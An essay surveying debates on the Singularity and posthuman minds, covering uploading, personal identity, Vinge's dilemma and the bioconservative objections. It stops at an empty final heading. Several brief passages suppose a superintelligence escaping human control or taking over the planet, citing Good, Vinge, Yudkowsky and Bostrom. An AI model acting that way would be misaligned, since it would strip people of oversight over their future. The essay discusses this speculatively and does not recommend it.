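# Life after the Singularity: would posthumans keep the capacities that humans value?

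## What did Singularity writers mean by life after the human era?

The Singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds more capable than humans begin to drive progress, so that older models of the future fail. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to general readers in the 1980s. Since then, novelists, programmers, economists and philosophers have argued over whether it will come, how soon and how fast. They have also argued over what would follow. If more capable minds replaced humans, or humans turned into them, those minds might lack things that people now prize, such as consciousness, love, play, curiosity or a sense of self. Writers on the Singularity have never agreed on whether such minds would lack these things, or on how much that would matter.

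### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The passage does not mention thinking machines. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of the narrower idea that self-improving machines would bring radical change within a short time.

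*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

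Much depends on that proviso, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that it could not hold. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Vinge had been making the general case for a decade, and in a talk to computer engineers (Vinge, 2005) he traced it to his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. But the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a NASA symposium, established the term. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he considered superhuman intelligence its essence. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary progress. Vinge expected that progress without superhuman minds would produce a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

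Vinge's case for a sudden break rests on how fast different systems can test solutions. Natural selection tests them in the real world, over generations. Humans can test them in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Vinge saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

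Vinge predicted in the essay's abstract that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. He listed human extinction as one possibility, but thought another might be more frightening. In that outcome, the posthuman world would still have jobs for minds of about human ability, as components of larger minds or controllers of autonomous devices. Some might only process signals. Others might closely resemble people but have a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These minds might be the closest thing to humans left.

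In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors, those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and lifetimes could stretch almost without limit. But the successors would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, and they could copy and merge pieces of a self, or enlarge or shrink a self to fit the problem at hand. Vinge concluded that such a world is too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, which presupposes separate and stable minds. He still thought that much of what we value "need never be lost". His examples were knowledge, memory and thought, which a very good computer might be expected to have, and did not include affection, humour or play.

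### The vocabulary

In the later debate, a posthuman is a being with at least one basic capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. The definition covers people who have enhanced themselves and machines that were never people, and a posthuman need not be smarter than us in every way. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

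Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. However much a dog's mind were sped up, he suggested, a thousand years of living as a dog might still produce no human insight. He complained that most speculation was based on weak superhumanity, when strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future.

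An upload is a human mind that runs as software. Bostrom describes the procedure in three steps. First, someone scans a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and feeding the slices into automated microscopes. Second, they reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Third, they run the result on a powerful computer. If all goes well, the original mind continues with its memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Bostrom found enthusiasts divided on whether the upload would be conscious and whether the person would have survived the transfer.

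Once a mind is software, its owner can copy it, speed it up and edit it. Vinge remarked in 1998 that copying and speeding up give only weak superhumanity, since the uploads would not become much greater within themselves. An unedited upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain would still have whatever sense of humour it started with, assuming it has experiences at all. The worry about lost capacities therefore applies mainly to uploads that have been edited and to minds that never came from a human brain.

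Moral philosophers also distinguish between valuing something as final, for its own sake, and valuing it as instrumental, for what it brings. People can value friendship in both ways, since they enjoy their friends and also get help from them when moving house. A mind that valued friendship only for the help would drop it once it could get that help more easily by contract, and would have no reason to regret the change. So if posthumans found a human trait useful, its usefulness would give them a reason to keep it only as long as nothing else worked better.

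### Who was arguing, and where

Most early followers of the idea encountered it through fiction, and people still associate the two. The SF Encyclopedia describes the usual outcome as a kind of transcendence without the mysticism, and quotes the jibe "the Rapture for nerds" from Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*.

The serious argument moved online, to the Extropy Institute's mailing list. Max More and Tom Morrow, who had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, founded the institute in 1992 to promote transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. The Extropians list, as it was called, introduced many people to such ideas in the mid-1990s. Bostrom, who was part of that community, names the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, the futurist Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson among the list's more thoughtful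 regulars. He concedes that the quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly", but says the best were well ahead of anything in print.

The fifteen posts from September 1998 by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) make both halves of that verdict easy to believe. They include careful exchanges on economic growth, and also an announcement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer, that he could probably build a mind of transhuman ability within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project.

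The same people then built the movement's institutions. Early in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academically respectable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He also started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", for people no longer startled by the wilder prospects. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg joined him there. From late 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to a successor site, LessWrong, which has hosted much of the discussion since.

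This continuity helped the argument, because people remembered each other's old objections and kept answering them. It also means that when a 1998 mailing list, an Oxford institute and a 2009 blog appear to agree, they should not count as three independent sources. Most members of this circle, for instance, assumed that a mind can run on a computer. Vinge had found the same general agreement at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, and he noted that a workshop on that theme was unlikely to attract sceptics.

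### What there is to lose

Two lists from this circle define the dispute. Bostrom gave the first in an essay on the future of human evolution. It covers the kinds of activity that seem to make human life worth living, such as humour, love, game-playing, art, friendship and many others. He left the list open, and a world could presumably lack one or two of these and still be a good place.

Yudkowsky's list is shorter and much stricter. In *In Praise of Boredom*, which he published on 18 January 2009, he named three qualities: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He admitted that making any such list was a fool's errand, given how complicated human nature is. His claim was that to lose any one of the three is to lose most of the expected value of the future, and that an alien species which had evolved just these few might be worth befriending. Boredom looks odd in that company. He meant by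 it the human wish for a steady stream of new things, and the summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted on LessWrong gives the flavour: people do not want to tire of breathing or thinking, but they do want to tire of the same level of the same video game. (His reasons for doubting that other minds would share the wish belong to the question of whether a superintelligence would keep human values.)

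Bostrom listed things that people do, and Yudkowsky listed the dispositions that lie underneath. The two lists overlap, since love without sympathy is hard to picture and a creature that never tired of one game would not have much of a culture of games. But a civilisation could write comedies, hold tournaments and form close partnerships without anyone in it experiencing any of this. It would have most of the activities on Bostrom's list, yet by Yudkowsky's standard it would have lost nearly everything. Bostrom would not be satisfied either, since he used the term "eudaemonic agent" for one that keeps consciousness as well as the worthwhile activities, but the example shows why a list of activities is not enough on its own. Both men based their lists on their own reflection about what matters, and another culture might well have put worship or honour near the top.

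### Four ways to lose it

The writers also imagined different ways such things might disappear, and they often shifted between them. Play, one item on Bostrom's list, illustrates the differences.

- A woman uploads her mind and enlarges it by stages. At each stage the old games are a little duller, and in the end she has no use for games at all. She has outgrown them. Vinge's remarks on minds that must keep growing in order to live for ever point this way.
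- Many uploads compete for work. Those who spend an hour a day at play lose contracts to those who do not, and the winners make more copies of themselves. After enough rounds hardly any players are left, though nobody wanted that result. Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios are of this type.
- Engineers build a superintelligence for some other purpose. It never played and has no wish to, and once it controls the future, the creatures who did play are gone or have no say. Yudkowsky spent much of his career on this possibility.
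- A group with enough power decides that play is a waste of resources and builds the decision into institutions or machines that no later generation can alter. Everyone may still be able to play. A bad set of values has become permanent.

A reason to dismiss one of these stories may not apply to the others. The woman in the first agreed to every step, so anyone who objects has to explain what went wrong, or show that the person at the end is no longer the one who agreed. Consent is irrelevant in the second, because the outcome would be the same even if each upload sincerely loved games. That outcome depends on whether the competitors can bind themselves to some limit. In the third, the loss lies in what the future contains, since no mind loses anything it had, and it would have to be prevented in the design. Human beings with ordinary capacities could bring about the fourth without any new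 kinds of mind.

The stories can also overlap. A superintelligence that never cared about play and that nobody can dislodge combines the third and fourth. A person might also start cutting down her own capacities because her rivals had done so, which combines the first and second.

### Can anything be known about such minds?

Vinge's essay gives a reason to doubt an assumption that all four stories share, that people can say something true about posthumans in advance. He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. The name "singularity" expresses the same idea. The Long Now Foundation explains, with a line from Stephen Hawking, that the laws of science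 and our ability to predict both break down at the singularity inside a black hole. Vinge applied the metaphor to human events.

Vinge did not write as if the wall were really opaque. The essay that describes it also describes the dedicated minds in their niches and the selves that merge and divide. If we really could not see past the wall, there would be little point in asking whether posthumans will love or play, and no point in trying to influence the answer.

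The Extropians took this up in September 1998. Finney questioned a popular analogy, which holds that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, and that humans can therefore understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about humans. Insects probably don't understand anything at all, in our sense of the word, so their failure to understand people proves little. To make the analogy work, one has to replace "understanding" with something that insects do have. Finney proposed a model of the world, which evolution has built into their instincts. A butterfly uses a limited but accurate model of its surroundings to find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to.

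The test is whether that model predicts human behaviour in its own terms. Finney thought it does so fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and this counts as a successful prediction because some of the humans who approach them want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better. They thrive around humans, often to our detriment, though none of them understands what a city is for. By the same reasoning, people might predict some posthuman behaviour at a level they can understand, even if most posthuman thought is beyond them. Finney suggested that such predictions could come from Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution, which apply to anything that competes and reproduces.

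Vinge conceded a good deal in his answer, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is a much weaker claim than that life after the Singularity is unknowable. He added that he liked to speculate about the posthuman environment, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, putting a very sudden takeoff through widely distributed systems first. Hanson had hoped for a precise thesis to criticise, and was frustrated that Vinge seemed to be saying only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

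Yudkowsky tried to defend the wall by separating it from the question of speed. He suggested that most people would accept that the world will be unrecognisable to us in a million or a billion years. If they balk at hearing the same about the coming decades, they are objecting to the pace, and fast minds could do a billion years of thinking in very little outside time. This is a fair reply to people who object only to the dates, but it doesn't answer Finney's point that competition shapes whatever reproduces, which would apply in a billion years as much as in the near future.

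Finney's reply defeats the claim that a lesser mind can know nothing about a greater one, but it supports less than his examples suggest. He chose insects that have done well. Others had instincts that suited a world without farms and pesticides and gave no warning of either. The butterfly's success also depends on its ancestors' long history of fleeing large animals, because a human with a net is, for its purposes, another large animal. Humans have no such history with posthumans, and if Vinge is right about the pace of change, they will not have time to evolve suitable instincts. They can partly compensate by reasoning about situations they have never met, which butterflies cannot do.

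The larger gap is that the butterfly's model covers what humans do to butterflies but not what humans feel or care about. Fleeing works equally well whether a collector, a bored child or a machine holds the net. Applied to posthumans, Finney's argument gives grounds to expect some success in predicting how they would use resources, compete or treat obstacles, which helps a good deal with the story about competition. The argument gives no comparable grounds for predicting whether they would be conscious, and consciousness is on Yudkowsky's list and part of Bostrom's standard.

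Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, reached the same gap through economics. He thought the Singularity had in a sense already happened, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 and a human chief executive makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of earlier processing by other people. Direct links between brains would transform individuals, he argued, but the large-scale process would go on much as it does in a modern market. He added, however, that human beings might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest increase in national product. Sullivan was discussing the limits of science fiction, but his remark applies equally to forecasts, which could get every economic quantity right and still miss that everybody had disappeared.

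One poster, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the wall would recede as people approached it. Augmented people would see further, still call themselves human, and always find the Singularity ahead of them, so "horizon" would be the better word. In his reply of 19 September, Vinge granted that someone who became greater than human might well see it that way. He kept his own word because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human, and because "horizon" implies that the same traveller arrives on the far side. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child certainly includes all that the embryo was, and one could call it simply an enhanced embryo, but to Vinge the change seemed too great for that description.

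## Would a mind that outgrew the human still be the same person?

Vinge's embryo becomes a child without anyone dying. Whether a human could become a posthuman without dying depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already proposed an answer. He cared about the question for a personal reason: he expected machines to overtake people in every field, and he did not want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk.

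### Moravec's operation

The best-known passage in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a brain operation, which he retells in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book. The patient is awake, with only her skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain and scans the top few millimetres. It writes a program that models this layer of tissue, runs it on a computer beside the bed, and corrects the program until its signals match those of the living cells. The patient can then hold down a button that makes the program's output override the tissue's, and she should notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the old body dies. The patient opens her eyes in a new body, without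 ever having lost her train of thought.

To explain why this patient has survived, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) contrasted two theories of what a person is. On "body identity", a person is the stuff of one particular body, and even a perfect copy is an impostor. On "pattern identity", which Moravec defended, a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence, which remains a single message however many books print it and survives until the last copy is gone. On this view, two copies of a person are one person at the moment of copying, and destroying either copy at once would kill nobody.

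Unlike a sentence, though, a person changes over time. Moravec held that two running copies of a person would diverge, and that destroying one after a year would be murder, because by then it would be a unique human being. That seems right about copies, but his reason, that a process which evolves for a while becomes a different person, applies just as well to anyone who has lived through an ordinary year. Pattern identity, as he stated it, implies that a person survives the moment of transfer, but it gives much less reason to think the same person would still exist ten thousand years later.

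Moravec accepted this. He wrote that an immortal can hope only for "a limited continuity over the short run", because competitors keep raising the standard everyone must meet. He even thought it would ultimately make no difference whether machines continued alone or in partnership with uploaded people, since the universe would shape both into the same thing.

Some of the changes would start almost at once. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain could spend subjective hours deciding whether to catch a falling cup, and the wait might well drive it mad with boredom. Moravec therefore expected one of people's first edits to be delaying the onset of boredom beyond anything found in the most extreme intellectuals. He meant this as a practical fix, but it would alter boredom, one of the three qualities that Yudkowsky thought the future could not do without.

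### What a mind sheds without a body

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, took the edits much further, imagining a future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Uploaded humans live there beside artificial intelligences, and everyone trades work for memory space and computing time. The uploads have simulated bodies, which they need at first. Moravec noted that a person floating in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body to stay sane.

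Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit into fewer than 10¹⁵ bits, and supposed that simulating a body and its surroundings might take a thousand times more. An artificial intelligence of equal ability needs no such simulation. It also deals with data directly, whereas an uploaded human has to see an accounting entry as a heap of gold and another program as an animal or a demon. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. A few humans might make a living from "human-flavored art", but the rest would feel pressure to cut back on the simulation.

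Uploaded humans would begin by dropping the full body simulation, along with the parts of the mind that interpret the senses. A simpler program would let them experience colours, smells and faces in roughly the same way, but only in the details they noticed. They would still be slower than their rivals, so they might then replace some of their innermost mental processes, a piece at a time, with better ones bought from the AIs. Moravec admired the clarity and breadth of the bodiless mind at the end of this process, and said that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

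In *Uploading*, Filiss quoted that line and remarked, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Moravec could reply that a person may stop being human without ceasing to exist, since "human" describes what kind of thing the person is. But in his theory, the innermost mental processes were supposed to be the pattern, and the upload has replaced them. Only a series of small replacements links the final mind to the first. If that is enough for survival, Moravec's theory needs more than the idea of a pattern.

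Moravec did not say which feelings would be lost with the body. A fair guess is that many would be at risk, because so much of human affection, play and comedy involves faces, touch and clumsiness.

### Vinge's dilemma

Moravec's uploads change because they cannot afford to stay as they are. Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that people would have to change even in the "brightest and kindest" world, where they have got everything they could ask for. His argument takes up only a few sentences, and can be set out like this:

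1. A mind that lives indefinitely either keeps the same capacity or grows.
2. If it keeps the same capacity, then after a few thousand years it will look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".
3. So anyone who is to live indefinitely as a person must grow.
4. A mind that keeps growing eventually becomes so great that, when it looks back, it can have little fellow-feeling with the soul it was originally.
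5. So anyone who lives indefinitely ends up either as a tape loop or as a being with little fellow-feeling for the person who began.

Vinge posed the fourth step as a question, and added that the later being would certainly be everything the original was, and vastly more. He feared a kind of estrangement between the two, but did not claim that the original would have died.

Premise 2 is false if taken literally. Even at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁵ bits, a mind has so many possible states that writing out their number would take about 300 trillion digits, so it would not have to repeat one in a few thousand years. Vinge must have meant that a person with fixed abilities and habits would keep responding to new situations in the same ways. This is plausible, but nobody has lived long enough to test it. The only illustration Vinge cited was a 1967 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven.

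Speed alone, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, would not keep a mind from reaching the tape-loop stage. At a million times human speed, Vinge's example, one week of outside time is about 19,000 years of thinking, so the mind would reach that stage within days. Vinge suggested that it would probably "burn out in a few weeks". To avoid this, it would have to become a better kind of mind, as his speeded-up dog might if someone cleverly rewired it. That would be strong superhumanity, which leads to premise 4.

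I think premise 4 is the weaker of the two, because a gap in ability does not by itself destroy sympathy.

Adults feel for small children, and plenty of people feel for dogs. A change in what the mind cares about would break the tie, but Vinge gave no argument that growth in capacity must bring one. The premise also covers only the later being's concern for the earlier one. Someone deciding today whether to grow has to ask how much she cares about the later being, and she may care a great deal about a descendant who will hardly think of her.

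### Survival by degrees

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to soften the dilemma. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014, excerpted from a 2010 paper) explains the kind of case behind it. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, and both halves work well. The original person cannot be identical to both, since they are now different from each other. Yet the original stands in the same relation to each, and Parfit held that this relation, which he called R, is what matters, even where identity fails.

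Relation R consists of psychological links such as memories, intentions and character traits. Parfit distinguished direct links, which can be many or few, from the overlapping chains they form. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being forty, and so on. Vinge's growing mind has an unbroken chain of this sort, but steadily fewer direct links to the original. On Parfit's view, the original person need not die at any particular moment. She survives to a lesser and lesser degree, much as people already do over a long life, and the practical question is how fast she wants to lose the links. This removes the harsh either-or of step 5, but it doesn't supply the missing fellow-feeling.

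Chalmers argued that a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain. In his example, engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain every month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did. After the first month he is surely still Dave. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, then the wholly artificial Dave at month 100 is still Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing one per cent of a brain, or a single neuron if the steps are made smaller, can kill a person.

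Chalmers made a parallel argument about consciousness. If consciousness vanished during the process, either it disappeared all at once when some tiny component was replaced, or it faded while Dave kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both very hard to believe. He admitted that the argument about identity is a slippery slope, and that one could reply that survival comes in degrees. But if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us as well.

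He was less sure about destructive uploading done all at once. If a scan leaves the biological Dave unharmed, it is natural to say that the digital Dave is someone else, and it is hard to see why destroying the original should change that. Philosophers are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that the person dies. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* argues that gradual uploading can preserve a person, but that instant uploading does not have the same claim to do so. It bases this distinction on immanent causation, which is roughly how earlier stages of a thing bring about its own later stages.

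But Vinge's dilemma is about growth, and an upload that works exactly like the old brain has not grown. Chalmers briefly considered minds that do grow. He thought it reasonable to hold that the original person survives if the cognitive system is overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, even when the final architecture is wholly different.

The hundred steps are less reassuring when each new part is an improvement. If every new part only did what the old part did, Dave at month 100 would still tell the same jokes and love the same people. With improvements, each Dave resembles the one before, but the last may not resemble the first at all. Identity carries through such a series of changes even when resemblance is lost, but fellow-feeling probably depends on resemblance. So Chalmers could be right that the growing mind is the same person,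 as Vinge had granted, and it could still be a stranger to the person it began as.

### Schneider's objections

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person's identity would survive radical enhancement. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) follows an imaginary technophile who adds an internet connection to her retina and new circuits to her working memory in 2025. By 2060 she is posthuman and has little in common with unenhanced people. By 2600 she is a superintelligence that differs from an AI only in its origin. Schneider objects that this path is worth taking only if the technophile keeps her essential properties, the ones without which she would not exist. Otherwise the sharper mind and fitter body would belong to someone else, and knowingly choosing them would be tantamount to suicide. In a passage from a later essay, reprinted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies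 (IEET), she asks whether people who enhance themselves are merely planning for the well-being of a successor.

Which properties are essential to a person depends on the theory of personal identity. If a person is a soul, she has to ask whether the soul would stay with the enhanced body. If she is her brain, she would not survive having it replaced. If there is no self, enhancement cannot destroy one, though she might still like the universe to contain more intelligence. Most transhumanists hold a version of pattern identity that Schneider calls "patternism", after a term of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, a person can survive a change of material as long as her memories and overall psychological configuration remain. But radical enhancement deliberately changes that configuration, so the theory that makes uploading look safe also gives a reason to worry about enhancement afterwards.

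Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagined a product called Merge that augments a customer's mental functions and moves them all to the cloud over five years. They warned that radical changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity. Neither they nor Chalmers says how much change is too much. For someone who accepts a psychological theory of identity, their position and Chalmers's may differ mainly over the size of the steps. Taking the steps slowly doesn't help someone who thinks that she is her brain, because the brain is gone by the end.

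Turner and Schneider also objected to the idea that a mind is a program. A program is abstract, like an equation, and has no place in space or time, while a mind has thoughts that cause actions and lives through time. This counts against saying that a mind is a program, but a defender can reply that the person is the program as it runs on some machine at some time. Moravec's usual phrase, "pattern and process", allows that reply, but he undermined it when he wondered whether a mind that is ultimately a mathematical abstraction needs hardware at all.

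They advised "metaphysical humility" about what persons are, and provisionally recommended biological enhancements over those that replace the brain's substrate. That recommendation is sensible for a healthy person who has time to wait, but less useful to someone whose biological brain is failing.

### Forgetting as a third course

Vinge's first premise is that a mind either stays the same size or grows. It leaves out the possibility that a mind of fixed size might make room for new memories by forgetting old ones. People already do this. A man of seventy has forgotten most of his schooldays, but we don't think that makes him the repeating tape loop Vinge describes. Moravec assumed something similar for uploads, which could not hold all of civilisation's knowledge and would have to choose what to keep in mind at any one time.

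Forgetting solves the problem if the trouble with a fixed mind is that its memory fills up. If the trouble is that a fixed character runs out of new responses, forgetting only hides it. The mind would make the same discovery every thousand years and be delighted each time, while an observer with a longer memory would see the loop quite clearly. (Whether that would be a bad life is part of the wider question about boredom and endless time.)

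Forgetting also cuts direct links to the past, so on Parfit's view it reduces survival just as growth does, but the links it cuts are different. Someone who grows may remember her first century perfectly and no longer see why any of it mattered to her, whereas someone who forgets could find her diary from three thousand years ago, recognise none of the events, and still laugh at the jokes. She would have lost her memories but kept her sympathy and sense of humour. Forgetting may well be better for anyone whose main concern is the valued capacities, but it is an option only for a mind that is willing to stop growing.

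### Copies, mergers and components

Moravec expected uploads to copy themselves, send the copies on separate adventures and later merge the memories, each labelled with the body it came from. Different people could also merge selected memories. Because others would often have better skills, people would have an overwhelming incentive to swap, and eventually each person would remember mostly other people's experiences. A self would become a temporary bundle of mental fragments, much as an animal is a temporary bundle of genes.

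*The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) sets out an argument from copying that uploading is fatal. If you could survive one upload, it should be possible to make several digital versions of you. But you cannot literally become many, so you do not survive even one upload. Parfit's relation R offers an answer, since one person can stand in it to several successors. But Chalmers points out that this raises awkward questions about which successor has the rights to the original person's possessions and friends.

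For Vinge, such copying and merging were essential features of strong superhumanity. He suggested that rules for telling self from others might be based on the bandwidth of the connection between them. Two minds that exchanged a few words an hour would then count as two people, but they would be close to one if they shared most of their thoughts as they arose. He saw the appeal of a time when "we can truly know one another". But love and sympathy, as people know them, are felt between separate individuals, and it is hard to say what would become of them if either party could change how separate they were.

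If a self can shrink to fit a problem, as Vinge supposed, it can also stay that way and come to resemble the single-minded components in his darker picture. He thought the components that only processed signals would be more like whales than people. Competition might favour minds broken into such modules, for reasons that belong to the argument about evolution. Vinge remarked that his best case, seen from another angle, looked a lot like this worst one.

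His closing reassurance does not distinguish between the two. He named only knowledge, memory and thought as things that need never be lost. That leaves out consciousness, love, humour, play, the desire for novelty and the fellow-feeling that his own dilemma had put in doubt. A single-minded component deep inside a larger mind could know a great deal, remember all of it and think very well. Bostrom later argued that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it, but that argument would need more than those three capacities to succeed.

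## Would posthumans lose what gives human life its dignity and worth?

Bostrom made that argument in reply to writers who thought that people would lose by becoming posthuman even if the technology worked perfectly. He called them "bioconservatives" because they opposed using technology to modify human nature. They did not all fear the same loss, so a good answer to one of them may not answer another.

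### Equality, giftedness and displacement

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried that biotechnology could undermine equal rights. Liberal democracies give all their citizens the same basic rights, however clever or strong they are. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that this makes sense only if all human beings share something that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He called it "Factor X" and thought it came from human nature as a whole rather than from a single trait such as reason. If biotechnology changed human nature, he argued, some people might end up with more of what matters than others, and the case for treating everyone as equals would collapse. This objection would apply even if posthumans lived very good lives.

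Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, was more concerned with what enhanced people would do to themselves. He wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. He predicted that complete technical mastery of human nature would produce "a contented cow", a creature without loves or longings. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, made a more measured case in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003). Its members worried about effort, since an athlete's win is less fully her own achievement if she owes her speed to a drug. They also thought that knowing life is short gives people a reason to commit themselves and to make room for their children. Finally, they worried that people who treat every talent as something to design may lose their gratitude for what they were given.

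Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that machines would displace people altogether. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. Joy took Moravec's forecasts seriously but found no comfort in uploading, because he doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

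### Two senses of dignity

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of dignity and argues that posthumans could have both. The first is moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The second is a kind of worthiness or excellence that some people have much more of than others.

Bostrom thought Fukuyama was treating moral status as if its supply were fixed, so that granting it to posthumans would leave less for infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. Bostrom saw no evidence for this. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without a matching loss to anyone else.

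That history is less helpful than it looks, because the excluded groups could show that the supposed differences in ability were imaginary or irrelevant, whereas posthumans really would be different. Bostrom's better precedent was that peaceful societies already include both people with severely reduced capacities and exceptionally gifted people. Fukuyama could answer that these people all have equal rights because they are all human. Bostrom wanted to base dignity on what a being is and could become, whatever its origins. Posthumans could then have dignity, but this raises the question of whether a being that is much more than human deserves more than human rights. One solution is a threshold above which everyone has the same rights, whatever their abilities. But posthumans might have the power to raise the threshold, and neither writer could show that they wouldn't.

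The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought the damage to equality might start within the family, because a woman who knew that someone had programmed her genes might feel less free and no longer equal to the people who chose them. Bostrom replied that she would have just as much choice over her life as if chance had picked her genes. He also recalled forecasts from the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological harm when they learned of it. Those forecasts proved false, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting psychological harm without evidence, although the doctors in those cases were not selecting anyone's talents.

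Bostrom and Kass partly agreed about dignity as a quality. Kass had pointed to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a picture of where mastery leads, and Bostrom agreed that its inhabitants have little dignity. But he denied that they are posthuman, because they live no longer than we do and their rulers have deliberately stunted their intellects and conditioned them not to want independence.

So the novel is a poor example of enhancement. Kass's prediction could still come true if free people with superb technology chose to be content and stopped longing for anything. Bostrom accepted that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans. He compared them to people who waste their lives today, and thought society should respond with education and persuasion but leave the choice legal.

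In a later essay, *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom suggested that dignity as a quality might become more important in a posthuman world. *Commentary on Bostrom*, in The New Atlantis, objects that he ignored the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's question of whether human dignity depends on a moral order that people did not simply make up. This is a real gap, because posthumans who decided for themselves what counts as excellent or degraded would probably meet their own standard. Kass wanted a standard that would bind them whether they liked it or not.

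Bostrom also discussed a fear closer to Joy's, that a new species might enslave or slaughter the old one, or that the old might strike first. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi had cited this danger when they proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom expected a continuum of modified people that would overlap with the unmodified. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population do not gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, although they could.

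Height is a reassuring example because it gives nobody a decisive advantage, but a superintelligent machine might have one. Bostrom conceded that in a few decades somebody might be able to build a being capable of taking over the planet. He said its maker would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative. Bostrom shared much of Joy's fear, but instead of stopping the research, as Joy would have, he would have put the burden of proof on the people doing it.

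### The case for wanting it

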